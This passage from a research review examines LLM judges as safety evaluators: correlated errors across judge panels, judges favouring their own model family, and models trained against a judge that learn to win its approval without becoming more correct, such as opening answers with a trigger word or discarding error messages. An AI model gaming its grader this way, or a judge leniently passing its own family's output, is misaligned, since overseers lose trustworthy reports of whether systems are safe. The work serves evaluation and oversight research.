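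All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. Adjusted for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. Because this is a correlation across existing models, it doesn't show that similarity causes the higher marks. The researchers say that showing this would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable.

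Shared mistakes can produce this pattern without any favouritism. Kim and colleagues used one model as the judge and treated its answers as the answer key for the others, so a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

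### Nine judges and a simulated independent panel

Kohli measured the error correlation itself, using nine language models as judges. Two each came from OpenAI and Meta, and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Each judge read two sentences and said whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For instance, "The shop closed at noon on Friday" contradicts "The shop was open all Friday afternoon". A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli took the majority label as correct.

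Among the 36 pairs of judges, the error correlation ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, with a mean of 0.391. That mean gives an effective number of judges of 2.18 (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31), which the previous section rounded to 2.2. Pooling items with different right answers doesn't explain the correlation, because the effective number was between 1.85 and 2.40 within each of the three labels.

To measure how much the correlation reduced accuracy, Kohli simulated a panel with the same judges but independent errors. Kohli first tabulated how often each judge gave each label when the right label was "follows", "contradicts" or "neither". Kohli made separate tables for items on which the human annotators had mostly agreed, partly agreed and widely disagreed, so that the simulated judges would also do worse on harder items. The simulation then drew each judge's vote at random from its own table, independently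 of the other judges' votes, and took the majority. Kohli repeated this 10,000 times for every item.

The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, while the real panel was right 72.0% of the time, 0.2 percentage points better than its best single member. Kohli found that all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the items they agreed on.

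Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the 22-point gap to differences in item difficulty. This share is probably too low, because the items were sorted into three groups by how hard people find them, and an item that is easy for people can be hard for every language model. On the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

The effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18 when Kohli reworded the prompt, reordered the labels or made the judges' answers more random. When Kohli asked the judges to reason step by step before answering, the mean correlation rose to 0.456 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

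### Why better vote-counting did not help

Giving more weight to better judges might improve on a majority vote, which counts every judge equally. Kohli tried three ways of doing this. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's reliability and the right answers together, using only the votes. Accuracy weighting uses known answers on some items to set the weights for the rest. The third method also uses known answers, but sets the weights to reduce the overlap in the judges' errors.

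On the main dataset, accuracy weighting gained 0.2 points, less than 1% of the gap, and Dawid–Skene did worse than a plain majority vote. Across four datasets, the best result from either method closed 10.5% of the gap. The third method closed 20.6% on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority vote on another, and Kohli set it aside as unstable.

There are two reasons to expect such small gains. The judges' error rates ranged only from 28% to 36%, so weighting by accuracy hardly changed the vote. Dawid–Skene estimates reliability from agreement, so when most of the panel makes the same mistake, it raises the reliability estimates for those judges and lowers the estimate for the judge that got it right.

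Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme could extract a third independent vote from the panel, which is more than the tests show. At least one judge was right on 949 of the 1,000 items, but the methods tested had no way to tell which judge to believe on a given item. A developer facing a new case without a reference check has the same problem.

### Do errors converge as models improve?

Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, which suggests that shared errors will not disappear as models improve. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Similarity scores were higher in the more accurate bands on both benchmarks. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow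 instructions, but the researchers leave the cause open.

Those models date from early 2025 or before. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 much newer models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on the three datasets Kohli used for sentence tasks. They sampled 1,000 items from each in the same way. They report effective numbers, which the formula converts back to the mean correlation.

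| Dataset | Kohli, 9 judges: mean correlation | Effective number | Li and colleagues, 32 judges: mean correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 0.49 | 1.97 |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 0.43 | 2.23 |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 0.48 | 2.00 |

The correlation is higher for the newer models on all three datasets, and 32 of them together provide slightly less independent evidence than the nine older ones. Pairs from the same company make up 8% of the newer pool and 6% of the older one, a difference too small to matter. This isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits the trend that Goel and colleagues found.

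The newer models matched the human majority on MNLI no more often than Kohli's nine models did, averaging 66.0% against 67.5%. Capable models may now share a reading of these sentences that differs from the annotators', in which case some of the shared "errors" are defensible answers.

Li and colleagues also show that a panel has more than one effective number. When annotators split 60, 30 and 10 over three labels, the split is informative, and a developer may want the panel to reproduce it. A random sample of $m$ people reproduces it with an expected squared error of $J/m$, where $J$ depends on how divided people are. A panel with error $\mathcal{E}$ therefore does as well as $J/\mathcal{E}$ people. By this standard the 32 judges matched 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on the three datasets. A third measure, the variety in how the judges depart from human opinion, gave 4.2, 6.5 and 6.5. But that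 variety doesn't guarantee a better estimate, and for a pass-or-fail verdict the relevant figure is still the one near two.

### Does a judge from another family help?

Using judges from different model families helps somewhat. In Kohli's panel, the two same-family pairs had error correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. But the three most correlated pairs were all from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of independent judges fell to 1.93, because the best judges made their errors on the same items.

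*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) found a larger difference. Judges read 12,726 product descriptions and decided whether each supported, contradicted or left open a stated fact, such as a colour or material. Seven models from seven companies each ran under three prompts, making 21 judges. The error correlation averaged 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. The average over all pairs was 0.36, so the 21 judges provide about as much information as 2.6 independent judges.

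Each family in that study has only one model, so 0.53 is the correlation between a model and itself under a different prompt. Two different models from one developer would probably overlap less. Suppose these figures applied to the earlier example, in which one system in ten is unsafe and each evaluator misses a tenth of the unsafe ones. If the same model passed a system twice under different prompts, there would be a 0.64% chance that the system was unsafe. The chance would be 0.45% with models from different families and 0.11% with independent evaluators, so changing families is worth doing but leaves most of the shared error.

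Li and colleagues compared 2,000 random nine-judge panels with 2,000 that were restricted to at most one judge per company. On their measure of variety, the random panels scored between 3.4 and 4.5 across three datasets. The restricted panels scored about 0.1 higher on two of the datasets and no higher on the third.

The researchers achieved larger gains by choosing judges by measured overlap. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and searched for the best panel they could make by replacing at most two. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth for accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. Variety still rose by 25% to 56%, and the panel's accuracy rose slightly. The gain came from removing strong judges that duplicated one another. The researchers chose and tested these panels on the same items, so the gains on new items may be smaller.

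Some errors seem to be specific to one model. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took a model's preferred answer to each trivia or science question, sampled 15 more, and kept the wrong answers that never changed in meaning. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong in this way. The test was strict because the Llama model had to give the same wrong answer every time, and the Llama model was also much larger. But the questions were open-ended, so they lacked the tempting wrong options that raise agreement in multiple-choice tests.

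Tan and colleagues trained a detector to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones using the model's internal activity, then added a second detector that used another model's activity as it read the same answers. For a small Qwen model, adding a large Llama model as the reader raised the chance of ranking a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one from 82.5% to 87.9%. Adding a large Qwen model instead raised it to 86.9%, so a large model from the same family helped nearly as much as one from a different family. They also found that larger models make far fewer errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but about as many that stay the same. Asking a large model the same question several times is therefore a poor way to find its remaining errors.

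### The case for panels

Verga and colleagues had reported a more encouraging result in 2024, when panels of smaller, varied models outperformed a single large judge on six datasets. Kohli argues that the two results are compatible, because the earlier comparison was with the average judge. A panel averages out its members' individual quirks, so it will usually beat a typical member, but beating the best one is harder. On SNLI, Kohli's best judge was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the panel. Li and colleagues' panel of 32 judges beat its best member on SNLI but not on the other two datasets. However, a developer often doesn't know in advance which judge is best, and using a panel guards against picking a bad one.

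In the SynthAVE study, the panel was right about 95% of the time, compared with 92.1% for its best single judge. Three judges from different families were right 91.8% of the time on average, compared with 89.9% for one model under three prompts. An expert checked 100 cases in which all 21 judges had agreed and found no errors, as did a second expert who could not see the verdicts. The error rate among such cases is therefore probably below 3%, much lower than the 9.1% in Kohli's unanimous cases.

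The reference labels in that study weren't independent of the panel, though. A program wrote each product description to fit a planned label, and the researchers accepted that label without review when the panel's majority matched it, which happened in 88.9% of cases. A mistake shared by the program and most of the judges would therefore count as a right answer, except in the small audited sample. This inflates the panel's accuracy and probably lowers the measured correlation. In the 100 unanimous cases, the judges agreed with the planned label as well as with each other, so those cases had passed a second filter.

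Human annotators share errors too. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on the three datasets, about twice the figure for the models. But the correct label was whatever most annotators chose, so a misreading shared by most of them counted as correct. Kohli's simulated human panels drew labels at random from the whole pool of annotators, so they also leave out any errors that two particular people would tend to share. People may still be more varied than models, but these figures exaggerate the difference.

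### What is known about safety verdicts

It is often less clear whether an agent's behaviour is safe than whether one sentence follows from another, and researchers have much less data on safety. The closest large measurement comes from Li and colleagues, who tested 32 judges on 1,000 online comments, each rated for toxicity by at least 50 people. These judges, a somewhat different set from before, had an effective number of 1.68, which implies a mean correlation of about 0.58, higher than on any of the sentence tasks.

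That correlation combines two kinds of error, passing a toxic comment and flagging a harmless one. If every judge were simply stricter than the average person, the correlation would be high because they would all flag the same harmless comments, even though none would pass a toxic one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared language models with a cheaper and faster kind of grader. The language models repeated nearly all of one such grader's confident errors, but both kinds of grader tended to score work lower than human raters did. The paper lists several possible causes, including overly literal reading and shared training, and says its data cannot separate them.

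False passes do appear when a study counts them separately from false failures. In 235 of its 630 errors in SynthAVE, the panel confirmed a fact that the product description didn't support. In one case, it confirmed that a pair of safety glasses had a "flexible fit" frame, although the description praised the glasses' comfort without describing the frame. A judge that accepts "backup complete" as evidence of a backup makes the same sort of mistake.

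Other work on safety reports how often judges agree rather than how often they err together. *ShallowDefend* (2026) compared several judges' verdicts on whether an attack had made a model misbehave, and found only moderate positive correlations. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges often disagree about the same text, and that the amount of disagreement varies with the safety criterion. When two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so these results show that judges don't share all their errors.

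Correlations between judges' verdicts don't measure how many errors the judges share. Suppose that half the cases in a test are unsafe and two judges each get 10% of cases wrong, independently of each other. Their verdicts would have a correlation of 0.64, because both judges are usually right, but their errors would have a correlation of zero. To calculate the correlation between errors, a researcher has to know which verdicts were wrong.

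*JuryProbe* (2026) uses a design closer to what certification needs. It gives judges deliberately corrupted factual claims, with no reference to check them against, and studies how often the judges miss the same errors. When the risk of a shared miss looks high, it sends the panel's approval to be checked against evidence. The same approach would work for agents, with transcripts of known sabotage or deception in place of the corrupted claims. Without such a test, a correlation of 0.3 to 0.6 is a reasonable guess for judges that had no part in the agent's training. Training an agent against a judge can create further errors that the judge will miss.

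## How judges treat output from their own family

A judge that has learned to accept discarded errors will accept them from any agent. Self-preference is a separate problem because it depends on whose output the judge is grading. Suppose two agents submit backup scripts with the same fault. If the judge passes the script from its own model family and rejects the other, a blind spot can't explain the difference, because the judge caught the fault in the other script.

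Researchers often find that judges favour their own output. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered medical questions and then ranked all eight answers. Every judge favoured its own, including judges whose answers ranked among the weakest. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), Koyama, Wada and colleagues had twelve models write captions for 4,500 images and score one another's work. After adjusting for how generously each judge scored and how well each model's captions did overall, they found that all twelve judges still favoured their own. One LLaVA model also favoured captions from related models. The researchers suspect this is due to reused components and overlapping training data, so models may be related through shared data as well as a shared base model.

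### Separating preference from quality

A strong model may prefer its own output because that output is better. If the best coding model in a pool votes for its own programs most of the time, it may be grading correctly.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show in *Who Judges Matters* how much a judge's bias towards its own family can distort the measurement. They used four families of openly available models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 prompts, which gave six pairs of answers per prompt. A judge from each family compared every pair in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge graded text it had generated itself, so any bias towards its own family favoured another model's text.

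In each comparison, the judge divides one vote between two answers. Let $P(j,c)$ be the average share of the vote that judge family $j$ gives to candidate family $c$. The researchers split it into three parts:

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}.$$

Here $b_c$ is the candidate's general strength, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support it gets from that particular judge. The obvious test takes one judge and compares its support for its own family $f$ with its support for the other three. The result works out as $\frac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$, which mixes favour with strength. Awuni and colleagues instead hold the candidate fixed and compare judges. They take the support that family $f$ gets from its own judge and subtract the average support it gets from the other three judges. The candidate's strength cancels, leaving $\frac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$. (The factor is $\frac{4}{3}$ because the four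 judges' extra support for a candidate sums to zero, so the other three average $-\gamma_{ff}/3$.)

The two tests give very different results for Qwen and Yi because Qwen's answers were the strongest in the pool and Yi's the weakest. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the vote and the other families' answers 46.0% on average, a gap of 16 points. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7% and the others 50.1%, almost no gap. The other three judges in each case gave Qwen's answers 54.4% and Yi's 42.1%, so the Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family by 7.6 points compared with the other judges. By the same measure, the Gemma judge favoured its own family by 8.4 points and the Llama judge by 3.4, and the average across all four was 6.7.

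Quality might still explain some of this if a judge detects real merits in its own family's answers that other judges miss. To check, the researchers had people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them, and added those verdicts to a regression on 248 pairs. The same-family coefficient barely changed, from 0.370 to 0.382. However, the two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the pairs they labelled, so they could have missed small differences in quality.

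The judges were also unstable, with the winner changing in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the two answers was swapped. A judge with a steady but noisy preference would reverse itself at most half the time, so some of these judges must have been favouring an answer for its position. Awuni and colleagues counted each reversed pair as a tie, which removes the effect of position but also hides any real preference in those pairs. Among pairs where the verdict stayed the same, the lift was 21 points. They don't treat that as a better estimate, because the stable pairs are a selected group and some judges contributed many more of them than others.

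### What survives a stricter control

Many studies measure self-preference by how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer over another model's right one. The judge's answer is worse in these cases, so better quality can't explain the vote. But the questions a model got wrong are also those it is least able to grade. If it votes almost at random on them, its own wrong answers will get about half the votes without any favouritism.

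Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added a control to the measurement of self-preference. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and kept the right answer the same. They defined self-preference as the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer minus the probability that it votes for the substitute. They applied this measure to four earlier experimental designs, with 16 models and nine datasets.

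On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge gave 65% of its vote to its own wrong answers. It gave about 42% to other models' wrong answers, a self-preference of 23 percentage points. A 3-billion-parameter Llama judge was harsher on itself, giving 19% to its own wrong answers and about 31% to other models'. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference found without controlling for votes given to other models' wrong answers remained after adding that control. In 44% of the experiments, the judge showed no self-preference or favoured other models.

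This is less reassuring for certification than it sounds, because a judge that votes for another model's wrong answer also gives a false pass. Most of the effect that the control removed came from judges' inability to grade questions they couldn't answer, which is the problem described in the previous section. Such a judge would still approve wrong answers even if a developer hid every sign of authorship.

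For some judges, the remainder is not negligible. On open-ended instructions, Qwen judges with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters kept 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points of self-preference, about the size of the family lifts that Awuni and colleagues found. This fits earlier reports that larger models favour themselves more. Agreement over the answer doesn't seem to explain the remainder, because the results were similar when the researchers used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The control may also remove too much, because a substitute can come from any model that failed the same question, apparently including models from the judge's own family. Any favour towards those models would then count as part of the baseline.

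### Why a judge might favour a relative

One proposed mechanism is familiarity. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or piece of a word), and its own family's phrasing tends to be more predictable to it. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, judges gave the tokens in an answer from their own family a typical probability of about 50%, compared with 25% for an answer from another family. When the researchers added this predictability to their regression, the same-family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

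The paper does not present 61% as the share that familiarity causes. Something else, such as a shared standard for good answers, could make text from a model in the same family both more predictable and more highly rated. Coefficients in this kind of regression can also shift when a variable is added, even if that variable explains nothing. A proper test would change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

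*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares a judge's own outputs with other models' outputs that the judge found about equally predictable. It measures self-preference as a ratio, where 1 means none. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on a coding benchmark but only 1.03 on medical conversations. Familiarity could therefore explain nearly all of the self-preference on the medical conversations, but leave much of it unexplained on the coding benchmark.

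Self-recognition is another possible explanation. Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. The rubric experiments found a similar pattern. On the coding benchmark, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judge correctly identified as its own, and lower for those it didn't. But the causation could run the other way, because a judge that attributes good code to itself would produce the same pattern.

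A judge may also react to being told who the author is. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, using material with no writing style to recognise. Each of ten recent models chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and all ten then scored the selections on a seven-point scale. Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. This advantage fell to 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for each judge's strictness and the quality of each model's selections, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

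The researchers next paired selections that a judge had scored about equally, and labelled each one as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half the labels were false. Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had actually chosen it. Six judges both raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for those labelled as another model's. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered scores for feasibility.

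The experiment shows that labels matter on their own, but it provides little evidence about how judges treat an agent's own prose or code. Every selection used the same ready-made sentences, so the judges had no familiar phrasing to favour. Chae and colleagues still take the unlabelled result as evidence against familiarity, because each model's selections were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

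Other experiments with labels gave conflicting results. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) gave models false identities and found that their preferences followed the assigned identity. *Structured but Fragile* (2026) shuffled the model names attached to fixed cybersecurity plans and found that a plan's score changed by 0.0 on average when it carried the judge's own name. Perhaps a product name has an effect only if the judge connects it with itself, whereas the label "your own" is unambiguous.

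A tester can delete model names from the transcripts. Phrasing familiar to the judge is harder to remove, because it is part of the behaviour under test, and rewriting a transcript may also remove the detail that reveals a fault.

### Same-family leniency in safety verdicts

Most of these experiments concern answer quality. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) measured this bias on a safety question. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and had four models reply to each. A reply passed if it acknowledged the gap, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question, and failed if it gave confident advice as though nothing were missing. The same four models then judged all 200 replies.

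| Model | Passed by its own judge | Average for the other three judges | Gap in points | Gap after adjusting for the judge's general leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 92% | +2 | −2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 70% | +16 | +11 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74% | 79% | −5 | +4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | 67% | +5 | +11 |

GPT-5.5 judged 14% of its own replies unsafe, the second-best result, but the other judges put the rate at 30%, close to the worst. Part of that difference arises because GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge of every model's replies. Grok passed fewer of its own replies than the other judges did, but it was strict with every model, and after adjustment for that strictness it slightly favoured its own replies.

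Afrasyab combined all the verdicts in a regression that controlled for each judge's leniency and each model's quality. Sharing a provider raised the log-odds of a pass by 0.35 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.56), which multiplies the odds by about 1.4. Afrasyab then tried all 24 ways of pairing the four judges with the four models. The true pairing gave the strongest effect, which gives a p-value of 0.04, the lowest this test can produce.

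The study included only one model from each provider, so every same-provider verdict came from a model judging itself. Afrasyab points out that the data therefore can't separate a preference for the provider from a response to the exact model or its style. If the cause is style, switching to another company's judge may not remove the bias if that judge writes in a similar way, whereas a sister model with a different style might avoid it.

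Two independent clinicians also labelled 50 of the replies without knowing which model wrote them. The stricter one passed 52% and the other 70%, while the four judges passed between 66% and 84%. The stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the 31 replies that all four judges passed. By that clinician's standard, the judges' shared leniency was larger than their bias towards their own replies, and excluding a model's own judge would not remove that shared leniency. By the other clinician's standard, only GPT-5.5 was clearly too lenient.

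Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026) looked for the same bias in child safety using *CAREBench*, a benchmark of 500 prompts. These include requests that would help an adult manipulate a child and messages from children who have become dependent on a chatbot. Claude, Gemini and GPT judges score each reply. The researchers recalculated every model's failure rate under each judge alone and found no strong pattern of judges favouring their own family. The ranking of models also stayed much the same, except when Gemini was the only judge.

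Yet judges were less likely to reject replies from their own family, by 0.35 in log-odds, in an analysis of 7,489 individual verdicts that allowed for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate. That matches the medical estimate, and here too the "family" pairs were models judging their own replies. The two findings are compatible because the models' failure rates ranged from 2% to 58%, so modest leniency is hard to see and can't change their order much.

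The average bias across judges does not reliably predict the bias of any one judge, so a developer who wants to know the direction and size of a particular judge's bias has to measure it. Roytburg and colleagues found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, comparing news summaries, were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summary than for another model's. In the unlabelled test by Chae and colleagues, Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen model scored their own selections 0.67 and 0.90 points below everyone else's, though this probably reflects weak selections more than harsh scoring. Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, found only minor family preferences among three judges of writing feedback, and a majority vote reduced them further.

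### What the tilt does near a threshold

Suppose a developer will release an agent only if the judge rejects fewer than 5% of its transcripts, and an unrelated judge would reject 6%. If a related judge's log-odds of rejection are lower by $\delta$, a rejection rate of $q$ becomes

$$q' = \frac{q\,e^{-\delta}}{1-q+q\,e^{-\delta}}.$$

With $q = 0.06$ and $\delta = 0.35$, $q'$ is 4.3%. In 1,000 transcripts, the related judge rejects 43 instead of 60, and the agent qualifies for release. The same would happen to any agent that an unrelated judge would reject between 5% and just under 7% of the time. A 20% rejection rate would drop to 15%, and the agent would still fail. The outcome at 6% is uncertain, because across the medical study's 95% interval that rate could become anything from 3.5%, which passes comfortably, to 5.2%, which narrowly fails.

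Away from a threshold, shared errors do more damage than a tilt of this size. In the earlier example, one system in ten was unsafe, and each of the two evaluators wrongly passed 10% of the unsafe ones. If the second evaluator has a tilt of 0.35 that applies equally to unsafe systems, its false-pass rate rises to 13.6%. The table gives the chance that a system is unsafe after both evaluators pass it.

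| | No tilt | Tilt of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.11% | 0.15% |
| Error correlation of 0.5 | 0.61% | 0.72% |

Removing the tilt from an evaluator with correlated errors would lower the risk from 0.72% to 0.61%, while removing the correlation and keeping the tilt would lower it to 0.15%.

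## What happens when the evaluator's verdict was also the training reward

Most of the judges described so far were not used to train the models they graded. A developer could measure such a judge's miss rate once and expect it to hold for similar models. If the judge's verdicts are also the reward, its miss rate changes during training, because training changes which mistakes the model makes.

Suppose the coding agent with the failing backup makes 100 attempts before training. Sixty are real repairs, and the judge approves them. Four discard the error message, and the judge wrongly approves those too. It rejects the other 36, which fail in more obvious ways, so it misses four of the 40 failures, or 10%. Now suppose training makes the rejected kinds of attempt ten times rarer relative to the approved ones, leaving 3.6 of them for every 60 real repairs and four discarded errors. The agent's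 failure rate falls from 40% to 11%, but the judge reports a rate of 5%. The unchanged judge now misses four of every 7.6 failures, or 53%.

If training continues until the judge no longer rejects any attempts, the judge will miss every failure that remains. The reward also doesn't favour fixing an error over discarding it, so the agent may discard errors more often if that is easier.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

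Only some grading errors get worse in this way. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. A grader with random errors might pass one wrong answer in five, whatever the answer looks like. A systematic error depends on the question or the answer, for example on whether the answer contains a certain word. A model can learn to use that word, but it can't learn to trigger random errors because they don't depend on what it writes.

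Suppose a grader passes a wrong answer with probability $m$ and rejects a right one with probability $w$, both at random. A right answer then earns an average reward of $1-w$ and a wrong one earns $m$, so being right is worth

$$J = 1 - m - w.$$

With $m = 0.2$ and $w = 0.1$, $J$ is 0.7, so the reward is weaker than it should be but still favours right answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty graders and concludes that random errors mostly slow learning. In one of those studies, a Qwen model received reversed rewards on 40% of its training questions. Its score on a mathematics benchmark still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when every reward was correct. Tolerance varies between models, and a Llama model collapsed when 30% of rewards were wrong.

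Egashira and colleagues compared the two kinds of error by training two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The grader had the right answers, but the researchers built specific faults into it. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. In one test, the grader also passed any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to start its answers with that word, and its accuracy stalled at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a faultless grader. When the word was "python", the model began to write program-like text with invented output, and its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

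The grader's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. In another test, the grader passed answers that were slightly too high or too low. The researchers then made it accept errors in only one direction, so it passed fewer wrong answers at first. The results got worse, because the reward now pushed the model to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate. In both versions, the grader ended up passing nearly every wrong answer.

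A judge's miss rate from before training is therefore a poor guide to its miss rate afterwards. Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates for graders come from fixed sets of outputs, which may understate how often a model in training finds answers that the grader wrongly passes. These faults also occur naturally. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies false passes in the tests that come with a coding benchmark. According to Gupta and Joshi, training on those tests inflated the reward without affecting accuracy on withheld tests.

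Earlier work found the same problem with reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) showed that optimizing against such a model first raises the true score and later lowers it. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that combining several reward models reduces the damage but does not eliminate it, because the models make similar errors.

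### A judge audited with a hidden answer key

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far a judge's approval can diverge from correctness when a model trains on it. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each training question from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. The same model then judged its own answers without an answer key. Zhou paired answers the judge accepted with ones it rejected and trained the model to prefer the accepted ones. A separate program compared the final answers with the known solutions, but neither the judge nor the training process had access to its results.

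The model had to answer in a fixed format without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers to study. On 1,319 test problems, the judge approved 71.6% of answers before training and 93.8% afterwards, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In longer runs of five training rounds, approval stayed near 90% and accuracy still did not improve.

The number of wrong answers hardly changed during training, but the judge passed 91% of them afterwards, up from 65% before. The wrong answers it passed after training were shorter on average and neatly set out, with errors in the arithmetic, so padding doesn't explain the increase.

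To check whether the reward was responsible, Zhou repeated the training but changed the reward from the judge's approval to exact matches with the known solutions. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between approval and accuracy moved by less than one point. With the judge as the reward, approval had risen by 14 points in the same comparison, while accuracy had stayed flat.

### Why judges from other families did not solve the problem

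Zhou also gave the answers to judges that were not used in training. The table shows how many wrong answers each of these judges passed in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Wrong answers passed before training | Wrong answers passed after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
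| Qwen 4B, Gemma and Llama, all required to pass | 44% | 55% |

The last row shows a strict panel, in which any one judge could reject an answer. It still passed 55% of the wrong answers after training, and the average over three runs was 65%. Shared errors are only part of the reason. Training had also raised each judge's miss rate so much that, even if the three had erred independently at the rates in the table, the panel would still have passed 47% of the wrong answers.

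Zhou's explanation is that all three judges respond to how plausible an answer looks. If a more plausible wrong answer is more likely to get past each judge, it is also more likely to get past any panel in which an extra vote to pass can never cause a rejection, however many votes the panel requires. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar result for averaging reward models, which cancels independent errors but keeps any bias the models share.

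Using the panel as the reward made the problem worse. The panel passed 41% of the model's wrong answers before training and 73% afterwards, again with no gain in accuracy. For a larger Qwen judge that had not contributed to the reward, the figure rose from 56% to 85%. In a separate test, Zhou trained the Qwen model against a Llama judge alone, and approval finished 40 points above accuracy.

A developer can create this problem without training the model. Zhou had a small Qwen model write 16 programs for each coding problem and kept the one the judge rated highest. Choosing from 16 programs instead of one widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true rate from 20 to 59 percentage points, while the share of programs that passed withheld tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

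This inflation does not always occur. When Zhou repeated the main experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model as both the trained model and the judge, approval rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs and did not rise in the other two. A developer who saw only the two runs without a rise would have concluded that the judge was still reliable.

### Why the gap cannot exceed the error rate

Zhou derives a limit on how far approval can exceed accuracy. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, and let $m$ and $w$ again be the shares of wrong answers that the judge passes and of right answers that it rejects. The judge's approvals consist of the right answers it doesn't reject and the wrong ones it misses:

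$$\text{approval} = a(1-w) + (1-a)\,m.$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives

$$\text{approval} - a = (1-a)\,m - a\,w \le 1-a.$$

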